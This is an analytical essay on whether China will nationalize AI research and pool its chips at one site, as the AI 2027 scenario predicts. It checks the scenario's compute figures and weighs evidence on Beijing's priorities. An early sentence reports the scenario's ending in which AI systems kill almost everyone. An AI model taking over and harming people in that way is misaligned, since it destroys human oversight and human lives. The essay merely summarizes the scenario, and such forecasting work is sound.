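# Would China Build a Single National AI Compute Zone? The AI 2027 Prediction Examined

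## What AI 2027 says China will build

AI 2027 is a month-by-month scenario of how artificial intelligence might develop from mid-2025 to about 2030. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published it in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on OpenAI's policy team, led the work, with Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen. Romeo Dean forecast the computing power, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging, as Lifland recalled in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview. In the story, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates its own AI research during 2027 and ends the year with systems far better than the best people at every intellectual task. A fictional Chinese rival, DeepCent, follows a few months behind. The story has two endings. In the one the team thought more likely, the AIs kill almost everyone. In the other, OpenBrain slows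 down for a while and a small American committee keeps control.

AI 2027 predicts that China will centralize its AI development. In mid-2026, the government nationalizes AI research, starts sending most of the country's new AI chips to one giant data center beside the Tianwan nuclear power plant, on the coast of Jiangsu province, and prepares to move its best researchers there. AI 2027 calls the site the Centralized Development Zone. The prediction was bold in April 2025, when Chinese AI was split among rival companies with data centers in many provinces.

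### Chips, watts and data centers

Compute here means the processing power of chips able to train or run large AI models. Because these chips differ in performance, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), the supplement behind the scenario's numbers, measures compute in H100-equivalents. One unit is the performance of a single Nvidia H100, the standard high-end AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Dean excludes chips less than about a quarter as efficient as an H100.

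A large AI data center is one or more buildings full of such chips, wired so that many thousands of them can work on one calculation, with its own power supply and cooling. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, OpenAI's Stargate Abilene site in Texas will need enough electricity for the population of Seattle, more land than 450 soccer fields and $32 billion. Analysts usually measure the size of data centers by power. A gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 megawatts (MW), is about what one large nuclear reactor produces. In Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), updated in November, the biggest operating site is the one Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, with about 1,037 MW for its computing equipment. Colossus 2 has about 946 MW and Abilene 824 MW. Epoch AI estimates that cooling and other overheads add 20–50% to such figures.

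In the AI 2027 scenario, China gets a lot of compute for one purpose in two ways, and the difference between them is important. It pools computers, which means putting them under one user's direction wherever they are, and it co-locates them, which means physically gathering them at one site.

### The Chinese storyline

By mid-2026, in the story, China is short of compute. US-led export controls limit the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China, and the Chinese state has given its AI companies little support. The country has about 3 million H100-equivalents, or 12% of the world's total, up from 1.5 million a year earlier. The authors itemize the increase in a footnote: smuggled Nvidia GB300s worth 450,000 H100-equivalents, two million Huawei 910C chips worth 800,000, and about a million legally imported Nvidia chips of weaker types, worth 250,000. DeepCent does impressive work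 with what it has and is about six months behind OpenBrain. (DeepCent is a stand-in. The authors rated DeepSeek, Tencent and Alibaba, among others, as serious contenders and did not want to pick one.)

In AI 2027, the General Secretary of the Communist Party, China's top leader, has until now preferred manufacturing and distrusted software companies. Party hawks persuade him that he can no longer ignore the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. He commits fully, and China begins nationalizing AI research.

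In AI 2027, the companies must share information, but at first they share only ideas because most are busy finishing work already under way. By the end of 2026 they are exchanging model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI, and dividing jobs among their data centers. One campus might train a new model while another generates training data for it and a third runs research experiments. Within about a year, all the best researchers have merged into one collective led by DeepCent.

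In AI 2027, the same mid-2026 decision creates the zone at Tianwan. The zone will house a new mega-datacenter for DeepCent, with highly secure offices and housing to which the researchers will "eventually relocate"; AI 2027 gives no date for the move. In mid-2026, almost 50% of China's compute is already working for the collective, and over 80% of new chips are going to the zone.

AI 2027 explains in footnotes why these shares are not higher. Much of the existing compute is busy with ordinary services, especially the recommendation algorithms of internet platforms and social networks, and much of it sits in small clusters too scattered to be useful. Companies have already placed large orders for new chips for other purposes and do not want to give everything to the national effort. According to another footnote, the zone has enough electricity for what would be the largest centralized cluster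 in the world, but the chips to use it are at least a year away, and one or two American companies will still have bigger clusters spread over several places.

In February 2027, Chinese spies steal the weights of Agent-2, OpenBrain's best model at the time, and the US President authorizes cyberattacks on DeepCent in retaliation. By then the zone holds 40% of China's compute, or 2 million H100-equivalents, and draws 2 GW. The attacks do no serious immediate damage. Having a single site helps DeepCent withstand them, because it has cut the zone's outside connections and isolated the internal systems from one another.

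DeepCent also has a hardware problem that centralization does not solve. Its chips are weaker on average and come from several manufacturers, which makes them hard to link efficiently, and the non-Nvidia chips cannot use Nvidia's software. Training is therefore slow and often fails. In AI 2027, the stolen Agent-2 fixes most of this within a month or so, so the merged project depends on a successful theft to run smoothly.

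AI 2027 predicts that by August 2027 the zone will have grown to 5 million H100-equivalents and 4 GW, and will hold 60% of China's compute. DeepCent uses another 15% at other sites for less sensitive work. China's share of the world's compute has fallen to 10%, compared with 20% for OpenBrain alone and 70% for all American companies together. AI 2027 describes centralization as China's only advantage. The US government has only drawn up a contingency plan by then for handing rival companies' data centers to OpenBrain.

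### Checking the figures

The text gives China's total only for mid-2026. The later totals follow from the size of the zone and its share.

| | Mid-2026 | Early 2027 | August 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's compute (H100-equivalents) | 3 million | 5 million (implied) | 8.3 million (implied) |
| Compute in the zone | site just founded | 2 million | 5 million |
| Zone's share of China's compute | – | 40% | 60% |
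| Power draw of the zone | – | 2 GW | 4 GW |
| Share of new chips sent to the zone | over 80% | 80% or over 90% (footnotes differ) | close to 100% |

These numbers are fairly consistent. Dean projects a world stock of 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, 40 million a year later and 100 million at the end of 2027. Assuming steady growth between those dates, China's implied totals are 11 or 12% of the world's stock in mid-2026, early 2027 and August 2027, close to the 12% and 10% in the text. The zone's growth is also nearly consistent with China's. From mid-2026 to early 2027 China gains about 2 million H100-equivalents, and 80–90% of that is 1.6 to 1.8 million, slightly less than the 2 million said to be in the zone. Rounding, or a few older chips moved to the site, would account for the difference. From then until August, China gains 3.3 million and the zone gains 3 million, or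 about 90% of China's gain.

AI 2027's wording is less precise than its figures. In the main text for August 2027, almost all of China's compute is working for DeepCent, but the footnote's figures add up to only 75%, with 60% in the zone and 15% elsewhere. The discrepancy is larger in the short summary on the AI 2027 website, where all new chips go to the zone and the zone has 10% of the world's compute. In the full text, 10% is the whole country's share. Dean's projection puts the zone's share at about 5% in early 2027 and 7% in August. Where the versions conflict, the full text with its footnotes is the better guide.

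Under the plan, ordinary users would end up with more compute than they started with. The rest of the economy has about 1.5 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026 and about 2.1 million in August 2027, which is the quarter of China's 8.3 million left outside the zone. Filling the zone with new chips is politically easier than seizing existing machines, but it makes the plan depend on supply. China has to acquire 5.3 million H100-equivalents in a little over a year, after acquiring 1.5 million in the year before. Dean gets the 5.3 million figure by assuming that China keeps a roughly constant share of a world stock that is more than doubling every year, and that the United States continues to enforce its export controls poorly. If either assumption fails, the zone is smaller or fills later.

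The zone would be very large, but its size is roughly in line with the growth of the biggest data centers. Dean's starting point was reasonable, since Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts worldwide deliveries at roughly 15 million H100-equivalents by late 2025, not far below the forecast of 18 million. The largest single site had about 300,000 in June 2025, and Epoch AI finds that the record has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that trend continues, the largest site in February 2027 will have between 1.5 and 2.2 million, depending on which past record the projection starts from, so a zone of 2 million would be about as big as the largest site anywhere.

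In AI 2027, China has about a tenth of the world's compute and puts most of its share in one place. By contrast, the 13 large American data centers in Epoch AI's database held a total of about 2.5 million H100-equivalents in late 2025, an average of less than 200,000 each.

### Who would have to carry it out

Even in a one-party state like China, several kinds of organization would have to act to bring chips together at Tianwan. The Party leadership sets priorities. Central bodies turn them into plans and rules, chiefly the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), which is the main economic planning agency, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which oversees telecoms, chips and much of the AI industry. Provinces and cities then do much of the work. They allocate land, approve projects, finance industrial parks and compete with each other for investment,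 under leaders who owe their posts to the Party organization above them. The title of American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* refers to this arrangement as it applies to AI.

Many projects involve both national and local bodies. Johnson's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* (2025) reports that the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence began in 2020 with support from both the city government and the national science ministry. CSET's *Wuhan’s AI Development* describes a project that brings together an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the telecoms company Huawei and a local high-tech development zone. Johnson sees technology planning becoming more centralized, with AGI among its top priorities, which fits the direction of the AI 2027 scenario. But central planners still have to take local livelihoods into account.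 In DigiChina's *Forum* on the current Five-Year Plan, one contributor is puzzled by the plan's caution over solar power and remarks that laying off miners is politically hard even without elections.

China's state-owned firms run the power grid, the telephone networks and the nuclear plants, including Tianwan, and the government appoints their top managers. Private firms built most of the country's best-known AI models and hold most of the chips. By Dean's estimate, Chinese users had about 14% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2024, and four private companies (ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu) owned 9%. Dean attributes most of the difference to chips counted under other countries, especially Malaysia and Singapore, which Chinese users probably rent or smuggle into China. A national project could pool the machines rented in Malaysia but could hardly move them to Jiangsu.

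State control over private firms in China varies over time. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, describe a cycle since 2017 in which the leadership shifts between seeking control and seeking growth, depending on how well it thinks China is doing technologically and economically. *AI 2027* predicts that fear of falling behind will push the state toward taking charge of the companies, but that fear could equally lead the state to loosen its control.

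### Four claims in one

The storyline is easier to judge as four separate claims:

1. **Nationalization.** The central government takes over the direction of China's leading AI research.
2. **Merger.** The best researchers from rival companies end up in one organization, which one of those companies leads.
3. **Chip direction.** The state decides where most new AI chips go, and sends them to that organization.
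4. **One site.** The chips, and later the people, go to a single place, at Tianwan.

"Nationalization" is the vaguest of these terms. AI 2027 describes no transfer of ownership, and the companies in its scenario still place their own chip orders in late 2026 and hold back some compute. The government seems to direct the companies rather than own them. A government could do this and still leave the laboratories competing, since it could ration chips among several of them without merging any.

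In AI 2027, China's AI companies can merge without the zone. By the end of 2026 they are sharing weights and dividing tasks across existing campuses, while the new site is still filling up. OpenBrain's cluster in late 2025 is also a network of campuses, spread across the United States, with 2.5 million H100-equivalents and 2 GW of power, roughly what the zone has in early 2027. AI 2027 assumes that fiber cables let these campuses work almost as if they were next door to each other. So within the scenario, a single site is not technically necessary, and its main benefit to China is security.

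The full prediction requires all four claims to be true, so it is much less likely than any one of them. As an illustration, if nationalization had a 70% chance and each later claim had a 70% chance given the ones before it, the full prediction would have a 24% chance.

Lifland told AXRP that he and his co-authors wrote down what they thought most likely on high-level matters, including government involvement, and then filled in details they knew to be individually unlikely. Nationalization is a high-level matter, while Tianwan and the researchers' housing are details. The merger and the direction of chips fall somewhere in between, but they have some independent support from Dean's forecast that China will unify its compute in a single national effort, with 90% of it devoted to AGI development by the end of 2027. Dean labels that part of the forecast "uncertain but informed".

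The date deserves the least weight. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander called the scenario "80th percentile fast", and his summary has China waking up to AI in early 2027, around the same time as the US government and at least half a year later than in the scenario itself. The AI Futures Project's own *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, though it does not cover the Chinese storyline. If China's decision were delayed in proportion, it would move from mid-2026 to spring 2027, but a political decision need not follow AI benchmarks.

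## The case that scarcity will push Beijing toward one national project

Export controls leave China with few chips to divide among rival companies, and the case for AI 2027's prediction starts from that shortage. *Why America Wins*, the AI Futures Project's reply to readers who thought its scenario underrated China, explains the reasoning most fully. Together, the reply and the scenario make an argument in four steps. First, China is short of compute and will stay short for years. Second, AI progress depends on how much compute a single project has, so a country that splits a small supply among competitors cannot match a leading American company. Third, a one-party state can order those competitors to pool their chips. Fourth, once its leaders believe that AGI will decide which country dominates, they will give the order.

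The team estimated that the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China about 15%, and expected those shares to hold through 2027. The best chips are made by TSMC in Taiwan, and since 2022 the United States has barred it from selling advanced ones to China. Loopholes and smuggling weaken the ban, but the team tentatively estimated that sanctions still make compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies. Those companies were also spending only about a quarter as much on AI chips in 2025 as American companies were. Huawei's best chips used wafers from TSMC, and the Chinese manufacturer SMIC had lower yields and worse performance. The team did not expect China to make significant numbers of its own chips until the early 2030s if American enforcement stayed mediocre, or the late 2030s if it became strict. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from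 an American competitor of the Chinese laboratories, also assumes that compute is important.

The case for pooling comes from comparing companies instead of countries. AI 2027 estimates that Google had about 15% of the world's advanced compute, as much as all of China, while OpenAI had 5–10% and DeepSeek barely 1%. If China put two-thirds of its compute into one project, that project would have 10% of the world's total, compared with 15–20% for the leading American project. The American project would have at most twice as much compute, which is why DeepCent trails OpenBrain by only a few months in the story.

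The team thinks China's large supply of engineers does not change this much, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. It modeled an extreme case in which AI systems enlarge the research workforce a thousandfold, with every addition as good as the best human researchers. Progress sped up only 25 times. On that scale, a two- to fourfold Chinese advantage in talent would make little difference. This reasoning supports pooling chips, but if extra researchers add so little next to compute, moving them to Tianwan would not speed up China's research much.

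### What pooling would gain

Suppose, for illustration, that five equal firms share the 3 million H100-equivalents that China has in mid-2026 in the scenario, though real Chinese companies differ greatly in size. Each firm has 600,000. Dean estimated that 20% of the compute Chinese users had in late 2024 went to AGI development, and at that rate each firm has 120,000 for frontier work. In AI 2027, the collective has almost half the national total, or about 1.5 million, which is 12.5 times what each firm has for frontier work.

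| Who is doing frontier work | H100-equivalents available for it | Collective's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| One of five firms, using 20% of its compute | 120,000 | 12.5 times |
| One of five firms, using 40% | 240,000 | 6.25 times |
| One of five firms, using 50% | 300,000 | 5 times |
| Collective with half the national total | 1.5 million | – |

Merging the firms accounts for only a factor of 5. The other factor of 2.5 comes from spending half of the country's compute on frontier work instead of a fifth, which firms can do on their own. Dean expects Google to raise its share from about 30% to 90% by the end of 2027, and Meta from 30% to 80%, without any merger. The one-fifth starting point is also uncertain, because elsewhere in the same forecast Dean gives China's earlier share as 40%, which would halve the gain from pooling. Differences in firm size matter too, since a company with 40%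 of the national total would have 240,000 H100-equivalents for frontier work even at the 20% rate.

Still, a factor of 5 or 6 makes a large difference in competing with American companies. Dean forecasts that the leading American company will use an average of 4 million H100-equivalents in 2026, with 28% of them serving customers, which leaves about 2.9 million for everything else. One of the five Chinese firms has 4% as many, and the collective has about half as many. A training run that takes the American company three months would take the collective about six months and the single firm about six years. This assumes that both countries use their chips equally well, which favors China because DeepCent has trouble with its mixed hardware. A Chinese leader who wanted to match the largest American training runs would have good reason to give one project many more chips.

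But the government could get much of the benefit in this example without merging the companies, by sending most new chips to one favored firm and leaving the others to compete with the chips they already have. The location of the machines doesn't affect the arithmetic either. In DigiChina's forum on the Five-Year Plan, Kendra Schaefer describes a milder response to the shortage. She says export controls are pushing planners to use existing compute more efficiently, through national planning, local oversight and wider use of cloud services.

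Even Friedman, a critic of Kokotajlo's team, credits China in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* with considerable capacity to direct firms, finance infrastructure and allocate land and power. Friedman warns, however, that a state's capacity is specific to the task. China has practice in building huge data centers, but getting rival laboratories to do good research together is a different task.

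### Secrecy and the guarded site

The reason to put the project on a closed site is secrecy. AI companies learn one another's methods by reading papers, querying each other's models, hiring away each other's researchers and spying. The AI Futures Project thinks these leaks are why the big companies in both countries are within a year or so of each other. A government that hoped to take the lead would want to stop the leaks, and a closed site would let it vet everyone who enters, control their communications and keep other employers away from them.

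A single site also makes it easier to protect model weights. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a podcast interview recorded in July 2026, Kokotajlo described a safeguard in which a data center has a single outside cable with too little capacity to carry the weights out. This limit would be much harder to impose on a project that trains one model across several campuses, because it has to move huge amounts of data between them. This is the best argument for the zone in particular, since pooling compute without putting it on one site would not provide the same protection.

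The AI Futures Project, which wrote AI 2027, said in its reply to critics that many researchers will quit if a government isolates them on a secure military base and bans their phones, and that too harsh a crackdown slows progress. The zone in AI 2027, with its secure offices and housing, is similar. China could make quitting harder than the United States could, but it would still need good work from people who did not want to be there.

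A country that is behind also has less to protect. While DeepCent trails OpenBrain, leaks mostly help China, and its researchers would learn less from outsiders if they were cut off. Isolation becomes more valuable as the project catches up, or once it has model weights it stole and must guard. Foreign satellites would detect the buildings and power lines of a site of several gigawatts, so its existence could not be kept secret, and a government considering a physical attack would have one obvious target.

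### Does the leadership care enough about AGI?

Scarcity gives Beijing a reason to pool its chips for AGI only if it wants AGI badly. The best evidence that it does is Johnson's October 2025 study for the Jamestown Foundation, which traces the goal through eight years of official documents and speeches. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued an AI plan that listed theory and mathematical models for general AI among its research aims. In 2018 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, that AI was a strategic lever in global technological competition. In April 2025, a few months after DeepSeek released its R1 model, he urged the Politburo to seize the advantage. That August the State Council's "AI+" plan linked AI to modernization targets for 2027, 2030 and 2035. Johnson concludes that AGI has gone from a distant research aim to an explicit policy goal.

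Some of that conclusion depends on interpretation. Johnson acknowledges that Xi did not use the term AGI in 2018 and says only that the AI+ plan "effectively" made applied AGI a national benchmark. The study's explicit references to AGI come mostly from local programs and research institutes.

Those programs look like broad support for many projects. Anhui province had a three-year plan for general AI and co-hosted a national competition with more than 300 teams, offering subsidies to winners who located their projects in the province. Inner Mongolia held another competition, with over 120 companies. Shanghai's program covered five subfields, including robots that learn from the physical world and AI modeled on the brain. Johnson also cites Shanda, an investment firm that was starting an AGI venture to compete with DeepSeek, as a sign that private money is following the Party's priorities.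 That may well be true, but the venture adds a competitor, while AI 2027 predicts that competitors will merge. The study's closest example of pooling is a 2023 plan by the city of Beijing to manage computing power across several clouds, which would leave the computers where they were.

Johnson writes that China has combined frontier research and practical use into "a single, state-directed project of geoeconomic power". Though it sounds like AI 2027, the phrase describes a national strategy in which the state builds computing centers, funds research and sets standards, while firms such as Alibaba and ByteDance turn breakthroughs into products on a large scale. Johnson calls frontier research and use across the economy "inseparable pillars". A government that believed this would be reluctant to put 90% of its compute, the share Dean forecasts, into AGI development. Johnson expects more prescriptive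 targets for compute and, later, new national programs built around large models. The study is good evidence that state direction of AI is growing, but weak evidence for a merger or a single site.

Other evidence is thinner. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 may mention AGI, but the LessWrong forum discussion *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5 year plan* notes that the reference takes up less than half a sentence in 140 pages and that the Chinese phrase is ambiguous. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee in April that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI at all.

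Even leaders who want AGI may not think that collecting chips is the way to get it. American Affairs finds more disagreement about how to reach AGI in China than in the United States. The heads of Moonshot and Zhipu, two start-ups, want to scale up language models, as American companies do, while others favor "embodied" AI, which learns by acting in an environment. The Wuhan project that CSET studied tests the embodied approach, and there are plans to extend it nationwide. Its supporters present it as an alternative to relying on large models alone. A government that backed several approaches would have reason to spread its chips among them.

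People who expect a national project can answer that Beijing has not woken up to AGI yet. In AI 2027 the General Secretary changes course suddenly, so they would expect to see caution beforehand. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* suggested watching censorship for signs of such a change, on the theory that a government that saw AGI as a security matter would restrict discussion of it. The scenario circulated fairly freely in China, and the paper judged the evidence ambiguous. Friedman objects to the idea of an awakening, which also appears in the AI 2027 team's later work, because it treats disagreement as a lack of information. Chinese leaders might understand the argument about AGI and still prefer weaker AI that they control and that serves their other goals.

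Kokotajlo himself now argues that slowing American AI would slow Chinese AI too, because Chinese progress relies largely on American progress. If he is right, China can follow closely with relatively few resources, which may give its leaders another reason to hold back from a national project. Such a project would make sense mainly if they expected the United States to pull away or to close off what Chinese laboratories now copy.

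### What the team has said since 2025

*Why America Wins* lists Chinese pooling among its "conservative assumptions", by which the team means assumptions that favor China. The list includes the assumptions that China centralizes almost all of its compute while the United States barely centralizes, and that China starts in 2026 and nearly finishes by 2027. The team says the American lead grows if any of these assumptions is wrong. The prediction therefore seems to be partly a test of whether the American lead holds under conditions that favor China, although Lifland told AXRP that the team thought the scenario's high-level choices were the most likely ones. Both may be true, but an assumption chosen to favor China deserves less weight as a guess about what China will do.

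The team's timelines have also moved. In its February 2026 grading, the AI Futures Project estimated that the takeoff AI 2027 depicts in 2027 would come between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding was then 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto 2026) reports that by August the team thought the world was moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours in July that events were going "roughly as I expected" and gave the end of 2028 as his median for fully automated AI research. His examples concerned the behavior of AI systems and the US government's dealings with AI companies, not China.

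The scarcity argument depends heavily on when the decisive period comes. If it comes in 2027 or 2028, China must rely on the chips it can get, and pooling them is one of the few ways to catch up. If it comes in the 2030s, China may have its own advanced chips by then, and the team agrees that it would be in a strong position. A leadership that shared Lifland's timelines could reasonably focus on chip factories and let the laboratories compete in the meantime.

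Traders in a small play-money prediction market on Manifold, *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?*, at one point gave a 9% chance that the Party would nationalize AI research by late 2026, the scenario's original date.

The AI Futures Project published its next scenario, *AI 2040*, in July 2026. *AI 2040* is "a recommendation, not a prediction". In it, American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Hamamoto lists its authors as Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo. Larsen started the project and had the final say. Scott Alexander rewrote some sections but is not a co-author this time.

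Hamamoto's long summary describes nothing like the zone at Tianwan. Under the recommended plan, dozens of companies in many countries catch up with the leaders, and China builds its new data centers in Canada, where the United States could seize them if the agreement collapsed. These arrangements are proposals, so they do not show that the team has given up its earlier forecast. *AI 2040* also sketches what happens without a deal. In one branch, the United States sabotages Chinese AI and merges its own leading laboratories into one national project. The team considers an unrestrained race the most likely branch, and *AI 2040* refers readers to AI 2027 for most of that story.

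## The case that Beijing does not want a single AGI project

Many China specialists think Beijing mainly wants decent AI at work in every factory, hospital and government office. Pooling the country's chips makes sense for a government that wants AGI before anyone else, but if these specialists are right, the chip shortage is a reason to use chips sparingly across the economy, and a project that took most of the new supply would get in the way.

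This outlook treats AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity. Its best-known statement, according to American Affairs, is *AI Superpowers*, a 2018 book by the entrepreneur Kai-Fu Lee. Lee argued that after a few researchers make a basic breakthrough, many ordinary engineers take over and adapt it to particular jobs, and the gains go to whoever finds the best uses. On that view, a second-best model that is cheap and widely used may be worth more than the best model kept at a single guarded site. Lee also put AGI decades or centuries away, if it is possible at all. American Affairs calls this perhaps the most influential Chinese perspective in practice, but warns against assuming that the government shares Lee's doubts about AGI. A leader could expect AGI within ten years and still think that the country with the most robots and the most experienced users will benefit most from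 it.

### What the plans ask for

The State Council's AI Plus plan of August 2025 gave this outlook numerical targets of 70% AI adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030. A month earlier, Singer and Sheehan had described AI Plus as a "policy meme", a rallying cry that made it easier for officials and companies to raise resources for their own projects.

Accounts differ on what the percentages measure. American Affairs describes them as how far six areas of the economy and society have integrated AI. Gong Ke, who directs an AI strategy institute at Nankai University, told a Davos panel in early 2026 that they measure how widely people use AI agents and smart devices, according to the transcript in Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China’s “AI+” Policy*. Gong's version is easier to measure. Under either definition, a laboratory that built AGI in secret would not raise the percentages.

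Gong also pointed out that the plan never mentions AGI or chips, and attributed this to a choice of emphasis rather than ignorance. The omission is evidence against the Jamestown study's interpretation that the plan effectively makes applied AGI a national benchmark.

Later documents also emphasize applying AI. In January 2026, MIIT and other agencies called for three to five general-purpose industrial models in factories by 2027, along with 1,000 industrial AI agents and 500 demonstration projects in industries such as steel and pharmaceuticals. The 15th Five-Year Plan, which the National People's Congress approved in March 2026, mentions AI more than fifty times, nearly five times as often as the previous plan. It promises to carry out AI+ in full and to "seize the commanding heights of AI industrial applications". The plan also covers frontier research, calling for breakthroughs in fundamental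 theory and core technology, but its only possible reference to AGI is an ambiguous half-sentence.

The zone would take chips needed to meet these targets. In AI 2027, the compute left to everyone outside the national project grows by only about 40% between mid-2026 and August 2027. The AI Plus target, set after AI 2027 came out, is 70% adoption by the end of that period. Cheaper models would make up for part of the shortage, and Dowson Tong of Tencent told the Davos panel that the cost of using AI in China had been falling for at least 18 months. Still, the General Secretary in the story would risk missing his government's main AI target in the year it fell due.

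### The critics of the race story

The journalist Garrison Lovely questioned the idea of a Chinese race to AGI before AI 2027 appeared. In November 2024, a US congressional commission recommended a program on the scale of the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first, and one of its members said that China was racing toward it. Lovely found no substantive proof of this, according to *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report*. In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the essayist Gwern wrote that year that a race is easy to win when only one side is running. The Wire China also concluded that China does not appear to be racing. Lovely's finding mainly shows that the American claim was poorly supported, and it does not rule out an undisclosed Chinese plan.

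In *An anon asks the question*, from early 2025, ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, staged a debate between a "Believer" and a "Skeptic". It judged that the Skeptic had the better case, especially on government policy. The Skeptic's best evidence is that a much-advertised AI "megaproject" had spent only $300 million, spread over dozens of small research projects, and that the AGI projects in an MIIT funding round aimed at data centers of just 1,024 chips. MIIT opened that round, which listed AGI alongside the metaverse, after the Politburo spoke in 2023 of developing AGI, using a Chinese term that can also mean general-purpose AI.

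The Believer answers that export controls kept Chinese clusters small, and that China would build bigger ones if it had the chips. According to the Skeptic, China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000, but scattered them among small sites that were often underused. Investors or officials who expected AGI soon would have concentrated them. This argument is more persuasive than any reading of official phrases because it rests on what people did with a scarce resource. But the evidence dates from more than a year before the General Secretary in AI 2027 changes his mind. ChinaTalk said it would change its verdict if the government or major investors radically centralized resources while changing their public tone.

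China's AI labs show more urgency about AGI than Beijing does. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that AGI is the company's goal, and the heads of Moonshot and Alibaba have said much the same. According to the Skeptic, these companies lack state backing on the scale of their ambition.

According to a 2026 article in American Affairs, the central government has not settled on a single approach to AI and supports several at once through national and local policies. Nobody has yet seen what Chinese industrial policy for one AI strategy would look like. This is compatible with Beijing choosing one later, so it is harder to refute than the claim that Beijing does not want AGI, but it is also less useful for predicting what Beijing will do.

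Graylin, who spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China, provides some of the strongest evidence about Beijing's intent in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*. After the United States allowed sales of the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip, the Chinese government required its companies to get approval before buying any. Remarks by Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, suggested that China had bought none by spring 2026. Chinese leaders would hardly turn away chips if they expected AGI in 2027, but they might well do so if they expected a longer contest and wanted to guarantee customers for Huawei and other domestic chipmakers.

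None of these critics discusses the zone at Tianwan, and the Chinese reactions of April 2025 add little. Many left China out of the story altogether, and commenters on the forum Zhihu mostly objected to the forecast's timeline or to what they saw as its anti-China bias. One blogger, Liu Wei, did report the prediction that China would consolidate its AI research, but wrongly said DeepCent would be founded for that purpose in mid-2026. The sceptics' case therefore bears on the zone only indirectly, because without a national AGI project there would be nothing to put there. If Beijing did want such a project, their arguments would give it no reason to avoid a single site.

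### Why merge what already works?

Competition among private firms produced China's strong AI laboratories, and merging them might destroy what made them strong. Graylin describes companies that compete to survive and earn their money in different ways. ByteDance's Doubao is a closed consumer product. Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai) gets more than 60% of its revenue from installing models on customers' own machines, and MiniMax gets about 70% from selling access to its models overseas. Alibaba gave away its Qwen models to win cloud customers, and DeepSeek gave away its models to attract researchers. A closed national project would have little use for most of these businesses, and the state would have to replace the income that now pays for research.

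Beijing would also find it hard to know in advance whom to put in charge. According to Graylin, neither the Chinese nor the American government knew much about DeepSeek's innovations before January 2025. If Beijing had merged its labs in 2023, it might well have built the project around Baidu, which unveiled its Ernie Bot that March. DeepSeek's researchers would then have been working on Baidu's plan or had no project to work on.

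New companies keep entering China's AI model race. Osawa, in *China’s AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded*, likens three recent entrants from other parts of the technology industry to Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash building language models from scratch. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the variety partly to the limits on Chinese developers and partly to Beijing's own priorities. Yu (2026), in *China’s Approach to AI*, calls the Chinese approach "managed pluralism", which fits this picture better than a national project does.

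This argument weakens if progress comes to depend mainly on the size of training runs. Competition helps laboratories discover methods, but once they all know the methods, five firms repeating the same run waste chips, which strengthens the case for merging. In AI 2027, the companies also gather around a leader that has already proved itself. Even if competition succeeds, the state may still direct the laboratories more closely. Graylin notes that the government has pushed some leading laboratories to adapt their models to Chinese chips before release, and can steer them further when it thinks critical national interests are at stake.

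### What past shocks did

People who expect a national project reply that official texts lag behind what leaders believe. Planners spend many months writing these texts for a whole bureaucracy. A government that had decided on a secret AGI program would not put it in a Five-Year Plan, and a foreign breakthrough could change leaders' minds much faster than planners could write a new one.

Beijing has already been through two such shocks. ChatGPT, in November 2022, showed Chinese leaders that their companies had fallen behind. Singer and Sheehan write that regulators first responded with a draft rule in April 2023 that developers could not have met, because it required all training data and output to be true and accurate. Companies and scholars objected, and by July the regulators had softened it. DeepSeek's R1 model, in early 2025, gave the leadership confidence instead, and controls followed.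 Officials in Zhejiang province reportedly began screening DeepSeek's investors and told headhunters to leave its staff alone, and some employees handed in their passports. Neither shock led to a merger. ChatGPT is the closer parallel to the awakening in AI 2027, because China was behind, and that time Beijing gave its companies more freedom.

A third shock came in 2026 with Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at finding software flaws that only selected American organizations could use it. Chinese officials worried that Washington would turn it against China, according to *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the cybersecurity firm 360, said that China needed its own Mythos. In the month or so before the report appeared in July, commerce ministry and NDRC officials attended meetings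 that the ministry held with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. They discussed keeping the most advanced models, including unreleased ones, from users abroad. One source said that officials also discussed treating leaks of AI technology as national security offences and restricting who could fund start-ups. In April the NDRC had already ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a Chinese-founded AI company.

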